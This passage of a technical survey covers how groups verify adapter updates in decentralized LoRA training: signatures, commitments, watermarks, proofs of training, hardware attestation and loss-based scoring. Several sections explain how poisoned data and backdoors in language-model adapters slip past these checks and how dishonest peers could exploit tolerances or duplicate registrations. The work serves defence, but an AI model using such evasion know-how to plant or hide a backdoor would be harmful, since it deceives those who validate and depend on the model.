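A peer can also equivocate, which means sending different updates to different recipients in the same round. Suppose a peer on a ring sends one adapter to its left neighbour and another to its right. Both signatures are valid, and neither neighbour sees anything wrong. If the neighbours exchange manifests, they will find that both have the same key, run, round and parent but different digests for the weights.

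When the rules allow one update per round, two manifests signed by the same peer for different updates in the same round are strong evidence of a violation. Only someone with the peer's private key could have signed them, so a third party can check the accusation with the public key alone, without trusting the accusers. The signed message has to include the round number, or the peer could claim that the two updates belonged to different rounds. To find the conflict, neighbours need to exchange only the manifests, which are tiny compared with the adapters.

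Evidence of a conflict must include two different messages signed with the same key. Two different signatures on the same message aren't enough. Standard Ed25519 software derives the nonce r from the private key and the message, so it always produces the same signature for the same message and key, but a signer who departs from the standard can choose another r and produce a second valid signature.

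Two conflicting results with valid signatures from the same key prove only that the key signed both, not that its owner cheated. A thief could use a stolen key to frame its owner, and a machine that crashes and restarts its training could sign two different results by accident. To prevent such accidents, honest software should save a record of what it has signed before sending anything. Penalties also do little to deter a peer who can easily register under a new name.

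### Publishing a hash before the update

If peers can read each other's uploads while a round is open, signatures do not stop one peer from copying another's update and submitting it as its own. A commitment scheme prevents this. *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026) defines such a scheme by two properties: the published commitment reveals nothing about the content (hiding), and the sender cannot later open it to show different content (binding).

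For an adapter, the peer can pick a random number ρ and publish

C = hash(public key, round, ρ, manifest)

before the deadline, with a signature on C. After the deadline, it reveals the adapter, the manifest and ρ, and everyone recomputes the hash. The random number prevents others from testing guesses about the content. An adapter's weights are hard to guess anyway, but a peer who resubmits an old adapter would otherwise give itself away, and so would one whose manifest identifies private data that others could guess.

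A copier who sees only the hash C cannot train from the update or resubmit it. The copier could publish C under its own name, but could not open it as its own, because the hashed data includes the first peer's public key.

The scheme does not stop two cooperating peers from sharing an adapter privately before they commit, or one party with two registrations from doing the same. Anyone can also copy adapters from an earlier round once they are public. A peer can wait to see what the others reveal and then withhold its own update, so the rules need a penalty for failing to open a commitment. The extra step also delays every round.

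### What current tools cover

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced it on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). An OMS signature is a separate file that covers a list of the model's files, each with its digest. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. IBM publishes instructions for checking that a named IBM identity signed its Granite models.

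OMS accepts ordinary keys and certificates and also works with Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the first stable release of the tool for signing models. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account, so they don't have to guard a private key for years. Sigstore then records the signing in a transparency log, a public list that only allows additions. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that anyone can check a model's signature against this log. Account owners who monitor the log can notice signatures they didn't make, but the log doesn't prevent a thief from making them.

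If a permanent key leaks, the thief can use it to sign malicious files, a risk that short-lived certificates address. A group that uses permanent keys needs a way to revoke them. It should also record when each update arrived, because a thief can write any date into a manifest, so the group cannot rely on that date to tell the owner's updates from the thief's. A peer that merely loses its key can enrol again if someone can confirm that it is the same peer. Sigstore moves the risk to the login account, and its public log shows the signer's identity, which volunteers may not want.

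OMS relies on in-toto, a format for signed statements that link a file's digest to a claim about the file, for claims about how a model was made. SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, defines one kind of claim, which records how the file was built and from what. In the GitHub discussion *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean proposes keeping these statements in a single file beside the model and adding new ones over time. Each statement refers to the model's overall digest, so a tester can add a signed result without invalidating the original signature. Validators of adapters could publish their scores in the same way. According to ralphbean, Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, did not yet sign the files it received.

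OMS supports any model format, so it can sign an adapter without conversion. The signature covers the adapter's configuration file, which names the base model, but the standard does not require a digest of the base model or a check that the receiver has the right one. The mismatched Llama adapter could therefore have carried a valid OMS signature. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as training data sources and model versions.

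CoSAI describes signed links between a model and its sources as a second level of maturity, after basic file signing, and says federated learning needs more research. Sharif proposes a signed chain from training data through fine-tuning to the model's outputs, but this is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. For now, a group that trains adapters together has to define its own signed fields for the base model, parent and training round. An in-toto statement with a custom claim would suit these fields.

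The coordinator needs to check an update's file format separately from its signature. Some older weight files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file, and a malicious peer can sign such a file. The coordinator can avoid this risk by accepting only safetensors, which stores just the numbers and a description of their layout. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle as an example of a rule that receivers might enforce alongside signatures. Weights in a safe format can still contain a backdoor.

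### Watermarks and other statistical signatures

A cryptographic signature is valid only for the exact bytes that were signed. If someone trains a finished adapter a little further and publishes it as their own, the original signature won't match the new file. Statistical methods can still find traces of the adapter's origin, but they give a probability rather than a definite answer.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's makers train into its weights. Bakr and colleagues designed one for groups in which no member should control the proof alone. Their scheme splits a secret random vector into shares so that any t of the K members, such as three of five hospitals, can use it together, while fewer than t learn nothing about it. During training, each member adds a small part of the pattern to its update, and the parts sum to the full pattern in the merged model. To test a suspect model,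 at least t members jointly measure how closely its weights align with the secret vector. They count a match if the alignment is at least four standard deviations above the average for unrelated models, which would happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

Bakr and colleagues tested full image classifiers, not adapters. The shared watermark remained detectable with 128 members, while a simpler design with a separate watermark for each member fell below the detection threshold with 16 or more. The shared watermark also survived the removal of up to 90% of the weights and further training on up to 20% of the original data. But the members in these tests followed the protocol during training, so the results do not show what a malicious peer could do. In an adapter, a watermark in the entries of A or B might also disappear if someone rewrites the factors without changing their product BA, which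 leaves the model's behavior the same, whereas a watermark in BA itself would survive.

The other approach needs no preparation by the makers. In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) try to infer from a service's images whether it runs a known base model, an adapter on that base, or something unrelated. They generate many images from one prompt and estimate how many independent directions of variation exist around each image. They call the distribution of these estimates the model's "signature" and measure its distance from the base model's signature.

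On five adapters and five unrelated models, the method scored 1.000 at separating the plain base from its adapters, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.855 at separating the base and its adapters from unrelated models. Ten models are a small sample, and Cheung and colleagues assume that the adapter's maker used standard LoRA training and did not try to evade the test. The result also depended somewhat on the adapter's scaling. Such a test could give an auditor grounds to investigate a service that hides its weights, but a coordinator that holds the files can get a firmer answer about the base from a signed digest and a trial on the model itself.

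## Proving how an update was computed

A signed provenance record can still give a false account of the training. To check it, the other peers need evidence that the update results from running the stated training program on the stated data, from the stated starting point.

Let s stand for the state of the training. It contains the factors A and B, along with any running averages kept by the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). One training step computes

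s_{t+1} = F(s_t, batch_t)

The claim is that the starting state s_0 matches the round's canonical adapter, that every batch came from the stated data in the stated order, and that running the agreed number of steps produces the submitted factors. The group has to fix the adapter, the data and its order, the number of steps, and the program's random choices in advance, because otherwise many different updates would satisfy the claim.

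A true claim about how an update was computed doesn't make the update useful or safe, since a peer can faithfully run a bad program. Nor does an update's usefulness show how the peer made it. *PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) proposes a blockchain design, mainly for full models, called Proof of Gradient Optimization. A participant publishes a compressed copy of its new model and a commitment to the full version. Verifiers check that the compressed copy makes smaller errors on a random sample of data and that a randomly chosen piece of the full version matches the commitment. Despite the design's name, these checks don't establish how the participant obtained the better model.

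### Repeating the work

The most direct check is to run the training again and compare the results. This takes as much computation as the original training, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat less of it.

Jia and colleagues proposed an early method, Proof of Learning, in 2021. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and shares these checkpoints with a verifier. According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the verifier assumes that honest training changes the weights gradually, and re-runs only the intervals with the largest changes. This check can miss a forged interval. Other researchers have since demonstrated many practical attacks, and Arun and colleagues think the method may suit only low-value tasks.

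In the Verde system, a client gives the same job to two or more trainers and accepts the result if they all agree. If two trainers disagree, a referee finds out which one is wrong without repeating the whole job.

1. Both trainers send digests of their checkpoints. They agree at the start and differ at the end, so the referee can find the first interval in which they diverge.
2. The trainers re-run that interval and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. They repeat this until the dispute concerns a single training step.
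3. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. Each trainer sends digests that cover the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there or where its inputs came from, the referee can settle the dispute from the program and the earlier digests. If they disagree only about the output, the referee runs that one operation.

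In a dispute, each trainer repeats less than 6% of the job if there are 20 checkpoints at each level, and about 1% if there are 100. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Adapters make the checkpoints much smaller because the frozen weights can be left out. For a full model with 8 billion parameters, 20 checkpoints take up several hundred gigabytes. The Qwen adapter described earlier has about 40 million numbers, and Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each of them, so a checkpoint at 32-bit precision takes up about 0.48 gigabytes. If a round has 30 local steps, as in Covenant-72B, a peer could save a checkpoint for every step in about 15 gigabytes, and the referee could go straight to the disputed step.

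Verde guarantees the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them cheat in different ways, the referee still accepts a wrong result, and if they all submit the same wrong result, no dispute arises. One party with two registrations could therefore defeat the check whenever both receive the same job.

Duplicating every job also takes half of the group's computing power, as *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper studies full-model training in which each machine holds only some of the layers. Trusted verifiers compare the numbers passing between machines with a running average and flag unusual ones. This takes much less computation than repeating the work, but it only establishes that the numbers look typical, and weak attacks can go undetected.

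### Why honest machines disagree

Verde compares digests, so if two honest trainers' results differ by even one bit, a referee could mistake one of them for a cheat. Such differences are common between different models of GPU, which split long sums across their cores in different ways. This can change the order of additions, and the order can change the sum because computers round after each floating-point operation. In the usual 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

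Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of additions. It computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel, but adds the terms within each entry one after another. On an 80-gigabyte A100 GPU, this added 126% overhead to LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With two trainers, the job would take about 4.5 times the computation of one ordinary run. The overhead may be larger on smaller GPUs. For training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 67% on a 40-gigabyte A100 and 374% on a 16-gigabyte T4.

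RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per trainer. Many people train in 16-bit formats to save time and memory, and for them the overhead of switching would be higher than these percentages.

Repeating a computation exactly adds much less overhead when the hardware is the same. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for full-model training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. A coordinator could probably use this by giving each duplicated job to two peers with the same type of GPU, although peers with rare GPUs might then have nobody to check them.

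The group could also accept results that match only approximately. It would then have to set a tolerance, and a dishonest peer could use all of it to push the adapter in a direction of its choice.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In Verde, the second trainer needs the training data, which rules out a hospital that trains on patient records. With a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital can prove how it computed an update without revealing the records. An honest prover can convince the verifier, a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so, and the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

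A verifier can check a long computation without repeating it. For example, suppose a prover claims that XY = Z, where all three matrices are 4096 by 4096. Computing XY directly takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random vector v and compare X(Yv) with Zv, which takes about 50 million. If Z is wrong, the two sides will almost never match. Zero-knowledge systems use a related idea, but the prover commits to the matrices and answers random checks without revealing them. For operations that are not simple sums and products, such as the activation functions between layers, the prover shows that every pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct values.

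Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply such proofs to adapters.

1. Before training, the peer publishes a hash of the initial model and a hash of the program's settings, including the rank, optimizer and learning rates.
2. It also commits to its data with a Merkle tree. The peer hashes each example, then hashes the digests in pairs, and continues until a single digest remains. It publishes this last digest, and can later prove that an example belongs to the data set with a short chain of digests.
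3. For each step, the peer selects a batch, either from a public seed or in secret, and proves that its examples belong to the data set.
4. It proves that it ran the model on the batch, computed the gradients and updated A and B according to the settings, while the frozen weights matched their published hash.
5. Each step's proof contains digests of the state before and after, so the peer cannot skip or reorder steps unnoticed. The peer then combines all the step proofs into one short proof.

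The calculation still includes the frozen weights, because the gradients of A and B depend on them. But the peer saves work because it doesn't need to prove gradients or optimizer updates for the frozen weights. Akgül and colleagues put this saving at about a factor of ten compared with training all the weights.

The proof system calculates with whole numbers, so the peer has to round every value to a fixed number of binary places. With the default of 14, 0.1 becomes 1638/16384, or about 0.09998. The system also approximates softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. In tests, these changes raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 2.2% at rank 8 and 2.9% at rank 16.

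A more basic difficulty is that such a proof covers a different calculation from the one the GPU performed, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues stress. Akgül and colleagues handle the difference by accepting any value within a set tolerance, which brings back the risk that a dishonest peer will exploit the margin. They report that attempts to do so failed because the proof enforces the limit at every step, but small deviations within the limit could still add up over many steps.

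The clearest evidence on computing time comes from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on an A100. Proving one training step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, and the cryptographic commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. For OPT-13B, the slowest model, the proofs and commitments for thirty such steps would take about 6.7 hours, and practical batches contain many examples. The paper also describes only plain gradient descent on one attention matrix per layer, which is simpler than the usual training with Adam.

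Akgül and colleagues report much shorter times of 16.8 seconds per step at rank 8 and 31.2 at rank 16. They also report that a laptop can check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds. But they don't name the base model or give its size, so their figures are a poor guide for a peer with a 7-billion-parameter model.

Proving only a random sample of the steps saves time. In a simulation with 200 peers, Akgül and colleagues found that auditing 10% of steps caught altered learning rates and forbidden data with more than 99% probability within two rounds. The result depends on how often a peer cheats. If each step has a 10% chance of being audited, a peer that falsifies one step has a 90% chance of escaping detection, and the chance of catching it reaches 99% only after 44 false steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that some attacks do their damage within a few steps.

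In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design combining sampling with proofs of the GPU's actual arithmetic. The trainer would commit to intermediate results during training, then re-run the steps an auditor selects and prove that randomly chosen entries are correct. They estimate that this would add less than 10% overhead to training, excluding the overhead of producing the proofs. However, they designed the system for training full models from scratch. They have not built it and expect a proof of concept to take about three years.

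### What ZKLoRA proves

*ZKLoRA*, by Roy, Potash and Villagra, describes a protocol that lets a user verify that an adapter works with a stated base model while the contributor keeps the adapter's weights secret until the user has met certain conditions. This differs from what Liao and colleagues' similarly named zkLoRA proves. *ZKLoRA* reports that verification takes 1 to 2 seconds per module. If a module is one adapted matrix, the Qwen adapter has 196 of them, so a full check at that speed would take between 3 and 7 minutes.

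This would help with the mismatched base models that Aharon and colleagues found among public adapters, but it would not show how the contributor trained the weights. An adapter that was copied or trained on poisoned data can work with the stated base just as well as an honestly trained one.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. When the program loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A coordinator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. This procedure is called attestation.

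A valid signature is evidence that a genuine chip loaded the approved program. It doesn't show that the program is free of bugs, and it covers only what runs inside the enclave. Akgül and colleagues used an Intel or ARM enclave for the software that selects the examples and enforces the settings. This added 3% to 6% to the running time. The intermediate results and gradients stayed outside the enclave, so the system still needed a zero-knowledge proof to show that the arithmetic was right. A peer would have to run the training on protected hardware, including the GPU, to do without that proof.

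The group then has to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip well and kept its signing keys safe. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make such chips, which is a serious problem for an agreement between states. A volunteer project may care less about this, since its members already depend on the same companies for their GPUs. It has more reason to worry about its own peers, who hold the chips and have plenty of time to attack them. A peer that extracted a signing key could forge attestations for programs it never ran.

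### Poisoned data and better recipes

Suppose a peer adds examples with a hidden trigger to its data, commits to the data, and follows the program exactly. A second trainer using the same data will get the same update, and the zero-knowledge proof and the attestation will both pass. These results are correct, because the peer computed the update as it claimed.

The commitment to the data helps if the group decides which examples each peer must use. A peer that added an example from outside its assigned data set could not produce a valid proof. But a hospital with private records builds its own Merkle tree and can put anything in it. Akgül and colleagues let the group limit certain kinds of data, for instance by capping medical examples at 5%, but the proof relies on how someone labeled the examples. An honest peer with poisoned data, the case that *ProtegoFed* addresses, could also produce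 a valid proof. If investigators later discover the backdoor, the commitment at least prevents a peer from claiming that it used different data.

Proofs of computation work better against other bad submissions. A peer that started from an outdated adapter fails the check on the starting state. If the program fixes the learning rate and limits the size of each step, an honest run cannot produce an oversized update. A peer that copies another's update cannot reuse the proof if it is tied to data assigned to the original peer. However, a bug in the shared training software would go unnoticed, because anyone who repeats the work to check it runs the same software.

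Suppose a peer notices mislabelled examples in its assigned data, leaves them out, and produces a better adapter. An exact check rejects this update just as it would reject a forgery. Lidin and colleagues object to exact verification because it forbids useful variation. Under Gauntlet's scoring, a peer can instead benefit from finding a better method.

A fixed training recipe makes it possible to define cheating. In Verde, once the client has fixed the program, data and random choices, every operation has only one valid result, so a referee can prove a violation without guessing at anyone's motives. If peers may train however they like, someone who slightly alters a copied update can claim to have used an unusual method, which is hard to disprove.

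A group could allow some variation by letting each peer declare its own program before the round starts. The peer in the example could declare that it will filter out mislabelled examples, and verifiers would then check that it ran that program. The group could still define cheating as departing from the declared program, but a peer could declare a harmful program and follow it, so the group would still have to test what the update does to the model.

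## Judging an update by what it does to the model

Validators can also test only the result of a peer's training, without checking how the peer trained. They apply the peer's update to the current model and measure whether the model improves on held-out data, which the peer was not supposed to train on.

### Measuring the loss before and after

The usual measure is the loss. For a language model, this is the average of −log p over the test text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. If θ stands for the current weights, Δ for the submitted pseudo-gradient and D for a batch of test data, the score is

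score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

The validator subtracts Δ because a gradient points towards higher loss. The number β sets how much of the update the validator applies. A positive score means the update lowered the loss.

Suppose the loss is 2.000 before the update and 1.990 after it, so the score is 0.010. An update helps on some texts and hurts on others. If the change on individual texts has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average over n texts is 0.1/√n, and a small batch can easily give the wrong sign:

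| Texts in the batch | Standard error | Chance that a true gain of 0.010 scores below zero |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.020 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 16% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 2% |
| 2,500 | 0.002 | less than one in a million |

These figures assume that the validator measures the loss on the same texts before and after the update. Some texts are much harder to predict than others, and this variation cancels only when both measurements use the same batch. If the losses of individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.5, using a separate batch of 400 texts for each measurement would raise the standard error from 0.005 to about 0.035.

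The choice of β matters as well. For small steps,

score ≈ β g·Δ − ½ β² ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient of the loss and H describes its curvature. If g·Δ is 1 and ΔᵀHΔ is 4, the same update scores +0.08 at β = 0.1 and −1 at β = 1. Lidin and colleagues, who use this score in Gauntlet, set β to a fixed fraction of the learning rate, because larger steps produced more negative scores and less consistent rankings. A validator that tests only a small step can approve an update that would do harm at full strength. Averaging reduces this risk, since each of fifteen updates then counts for only a fifteenth.

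### How Gauntlet rates peers

Lidin and colleagues found that a peer using the same strategy in consecutive rounds could get very different loss scores. The validator also has time to score only a few peers per round, so it cannot rely on averaging the scores. But within a round, peers that processed more data tended to rank higher, so the order was informative. Gauntlet therefore ranks the peers it has just scored and passes the ranking to OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which updates each peer's loss rating as it would a player's rating after a match.

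In a simulation, a peer that trained on 800,000 tokens per round earned a clearly higher rating than one that trained on 400,000. A peer that paused for three rounds and then continued from its outdated model quickly fell behind in the ratings. The simulation tested effort and faults, so it provides little evidence about deliberate attacks.

A copied update lowers the loss as much as the original, so Gauntlet also uses each peer's assigned portion of the training text to detect copying. The validator scores the update on a batch from that portion and on a random batch, then adjusts a running value μ:

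μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(score on assigned data − score on random data)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old results fade. Training usually helps most on the text that the peer trained on, so an honest peer gets +1 more often than −1. If it does so in 80% of comparisons, μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier submits an update that someone else trained on a different portion. Its comparisons come out either way about equally often, so μ stays near zero. The same happens to a party that uploads identical numbers under two names, unless it trained on both assigned portions.

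The formula depends only on which score is higher, not on the size of the difference, so it cannot reliably distinguish an honestly trained update from a copied one with a little real training added.

A peer fails Gauntlet's cheaper checks if it

- uploads nothing, or uploads outside the time window;
- sends matrices with the wrong dimensions or number format; or
- trains a model that has drifted too far from the validator's.

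For the last check, each peer sends two values from every weight matrix or other block of weights. The validator averages the absolute differences between these values and its own, then divides by the learning rate. Every merged update in Gauntlet moves each weight up or down by exactly the learning rate, so the result is roughly the number of steps between the peer's model and the validator's. A peer fails if the result is above 3. Peers report these values themselves, so the check is better at detecting accidental differences than false reports.

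Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75. Five failures in a row leave 24% of the original value, and eight leave 10%. The peer's final score is

peer score = μ × loss rating

so a peer needs both useful updates and evidence of its own work. The validator repeats the cheap checks every round on the fifteen peers whose updates enter the merge, so that it can quickly replace one that starts to fail.

Payments go to a wider group. Each peer's share is proportional to the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score. Lidin and colleagues chose the square to encourage someone with ten GPUs to run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones. The strong peer earns more only if its gap is more than √10, or about 3.2, times that of each weak peer. The gap may not grow that steeply with computing power.

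### What the open training runs showed

Only five peers per round received the full test in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, so if 100 peers had taken part, each would have been tested about once every 20 rounds. The finished model scored 51.0 on HellaSwag and 71.4 on PIQA, two tests of commonsense reasoning. A conventionally trained model given the same number of steps scored 51.0 and 71.9. Lidin and colleagues could not control how much data the peers used, which they estimate at between 100 and 200 billion tokens. The comparison model used 120 billion, so the result does not show that open training was equally efficient.

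They admit that a peer may behave maliciously in a way the scoring does not detect, and that a single enormous update can disrupt the merge before the peer's rating falls. To guard against such updates, they scale all submissions to equal size before averaging. The loss score offers little protection here because the validator applies only the signs of the update's entries, so multiplying an update by 1,000 does not change its score.

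Several validators can score peers on Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted the run, and the network combines their scores to set payments. However, the list of accepted peers came from the validator with the largest stake, so the others could influence payments but in effect had no say in whose updates entered the model.

For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues extended the quick checks to all participants. An update that helped more on random text than on the peer's assigned text now earned a negative score. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates at each step and 16.9 had theirs merged. The merge took at most 20 updates, so some of those left out may have been good. At least 70 different peers contributed over the run. Anyone could join without permission, but the project expected each peer to have at least eight B200 GPUs. The base model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,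 compared with 65.6 for Meta's older Llama-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text.

Covenant AI, the company behind the model, has since left Bittensor. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of exercising far more control over the network than its public image suggests. The company also complained that its projects had stopped receiving token payments. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation of the accusations. Dare and Steeves both co-wrote the Gauntlet paper. Their dispute concerns a risk that no scoring formula removes. A fair score is of little use to a peer if someone else can stop the payments. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, a guide to the network, the Opentensor Foundation controls the process for agreeing on new blockchain entries.

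### Testing adapters instead of full models

Both runs pre-trained full models on general text. The team later fine-tuned Covenant-72B without using the open network. The scoring method also applies to adapters, with some changes.

The validator needs to take care when it applies only part of an update. Halving both factors of an adapter leaves a quarter of its product, not half. If BA is the canonical adapter and B′A′ the peer's new one, the correct test model returns

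h = W₀x + (1 − β)BAx + βB′A′x

The validator can run the two adapters side by side without building a full matrix. This test also depends only on the products of the adapters' factors, so rewriting the factors without changing their products doesn't help a copier.

Adapters reduce the validator's downloads far more than its computation, because every test text still has to pass through the whole base model.

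Copies are harder to detect in fine-tuning because there is less data. ARC, for example, has 7,787 school science questions, or about 389 for each of twenty peers before any are set aside for testing. Peers also tend to go through such data several times. After a few rounds, the canonical adapter has learned from every portion, so the difference between assigned and random data probably becomes harder to measure.

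FDN (Federated Distillation Network), a small project that trains adapters to fix bugs in programs, looks for overlap in the data instead. Trainers submit a manifest of their data sets, and the project estimates the overlap from short fingerprints. In one round, three trainers each raised the score on a held-out exam from 60 to 200 out of 200. The first, with novel data, earned a reward of 289, the second, with 40% overlap, earned 198, and the third, with 91% overlap, earned 91. These figures are FDN's own, and the method depends on honest manifests.

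Fine-tuning also usually has a narrower goal than predicting text. The loss can improve while task accuracy falls, as happened in CrowdTensor's campaign, so validators should also test the task directly. FDN can do this easily because a computer can compile and run a program to see whether it works. Its first adapter raised the score on one class of bugs from 36 to 200 out of 200, while the score on a general programming test fell from 81.1% to 79.9%.

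### Voting with a stake

When validators disagree, the group needs a rule for combining their judgements. Blockchain designs often require each validator to deposit a stake. In *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (2021), each validator measures an update's accuracy on its own private test set and votes on it. In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023), voters test the merged update instead. If most reject it, the voters who accepted it lose stake, and so does everyone who proposed an update. An honest peer can therefore lose stake because of another peer's bad update.

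FLock, a later system from the same line of work, applies staked scoring to adapters. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, combine the validators' scores for update i as

r_i = Σ s_j r_ji / Σ s_j

where s_j is validator j's stake and r_ji is its score for the update. Suppose three validators hold stakes of 60, 20 and 20 and give scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The combined score is 0.48, although two of the three rated the update highly.

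FLock pays validators more the closer their scores are to the combined score. In this example, the validator with the largest stake is 0.28 away and the other two are 0.42 away, so the payment formula treats the validator that disagrees with the other two as the most accurate. A validator that notices a problem everyone else missed also loses money by reporting it. Paying for agreement also gives validators a reason to copy each other's scores. Since July 2024, Bittensor has defended against copying by keeping validators' scores encrypted until they are all due for release, as CVJ.CH explains.

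Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B with QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a compressed base model. They used a single cluster of 64 GPUs to simulate eight government agencies with separate data sets. In one test, the legal agency tried to plant a backdoor over 200 rounds. Under FedAvg and two other standard merging methods, the backdoor's success rate approached 90% within 40 rounds. Under FLock, the success rate stayed near zero, and the model's MMLU score rose from about 85.8 to over 86.6.

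Cheng and colleagues credit the validators with finding and rejecting the malicious updates but do not explain how the validators recognised them. Ordinary scoring should have missed the backdoor, because the researchers designed it to leave general test scores largely intact. They describe the paper as work in progress, and some of them work for FLock. The paper's headline 68% reduction in attack success is for prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, not for this backdoor. The backdoor test is weak evidence that staked scoring can stop hidden triggers until someone repeats it with a full description of the validators' checks.

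### Declaring in advance what should change

A single score does not show which of the model's behaviours an update changed. A medical adapter might improve medical answers and also change thousands of legal ones. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes declared change envelopes to look for such side effects.

1. Before training, the contributor describes the inputs on which behaviour should change, such as medical questions, and publishes a hash of the description. This region is the envelope, E.
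2. After training, the auditor gives the old and new models the same inputs from outside E.
3. The auditor counts how often their decisions differ. This rate is the leakage:

λ = P(decision changes | input lies outside E)

The auditor doesn't need correct answers because it only compares the two models. The hash prevents the contributor from changing the envelope to fit the result. The contributor must also report how much of the traffic the envelope covers, because an envelope that included every input would have no leakage, and that result would be uninformative.

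If the true leakage were 2%, the chance of seeing 149 unchanged decisions in a row would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 5%. An auditor who fixed the sample size at 149 beforehand and saw no changes could therefore certify leakage below 2%, with a 5% risk of error. Auditors who keep checking and stop as soon as the result looks good make more mistakes. In a simulation, repeating an ordinary test after every five samples wrongly certified 33% of updates that leaked exactly 2%. Usama and Qadir use tests that remain valid however often the auditor checks. With no changes observed, these tests need 172 decisions if the auditor declares the 2% limit in advance, and 451 otherwise.

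Ordinary LoRA training changed the model's answers well beyond what it was being taught. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions. The filing rule is to classify science and technology news as business. Anchoring adds a training penalty when the model's answer probabilities on a set of unlabelled questions differ from the old model's.

| Update | Intended change, plain | Leakage, plain | Intended change, anchored | Leakage, anchored |
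|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | +2.2 points | 9.9% | +2.2 points | 3.3% |
| Legal questions | +8.1 points | 9.5% | +6.9 points | 2.2% |
| News-filing rule | +82.7 points | 21.8% | +84.3 points | 1.6% |

Only a third of the decisions that the plain medical update changed were on medical questions. On the other questions, 7.7% of answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points, so an ordinary test would have shown only a small improvement. The news update leaked partly because "business" was always option C and the model learned to prefer that letter. Without anchoring, shuffling the options reduced this update's leakage to 7.9%.

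Anchored medical, legal and news updates could be certified as having leakage below 5%, usually after a few hundred to a few thousand samples, but none of the plain LoRA updates could. On a larger set of medical questions, however, anchored training gained only 1.5 to 2.2 points, compared with 2.8 for plain training. Helpful changes outside the envelope also count as leakage, so the method discourages accidental improvements in other subjects.

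Usama and Qadir tested updates from a single developer, one at a time and in sequences of four. In joint training, each peer could declare its own envelope, but certificates for the separate updates would not cover the merged adapter, so the validators would have to audit it outside the union of the envelopes. Repeating this audit every round would not give a useful long-term guarantee, because the permitted changes add up, and at 5% per round they total 100% after 20 rounds. Comparing the final adapter with the original model would give a more useful limit.

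The method also works only for outputs with a clear decision, such as a multiple-choice answer. In open-ended chat, running the unchanged model with a different batch size altered the substance of 11% to 21% of responses, so no update could be certified.

### What a good score can hide

If the validators' test questions leak, a peer can train on them and improve its score without improving the model in general. Even when nobody cheats, validators can select an update that scored well by luck. If they test twenty useless updates on batches of 25 texts, with a standard error of 0.02, the best of them will appear to lower the loss by about 0.037 on average. Reusing the same questions every round makes the problem worse, because the group keeps selecting updates that happen to score well on them.

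Gauntlet draws its random test batches from the training text, which is reasonable when the text has many billions of tokens. With a small fine-tuning set, validators need separate questions, preferably chosen after the submission deadline. Keeping the questions secret stops peers from training on them, but nobody else can check the scores until the validators publish the questions. A group should also reserve one set for a final test and not use it for any earlier decision. Usama and Qadir reserved 11,951 questions for this, and their anchored medical, legal and news adapters earned certificates again on the new questions.

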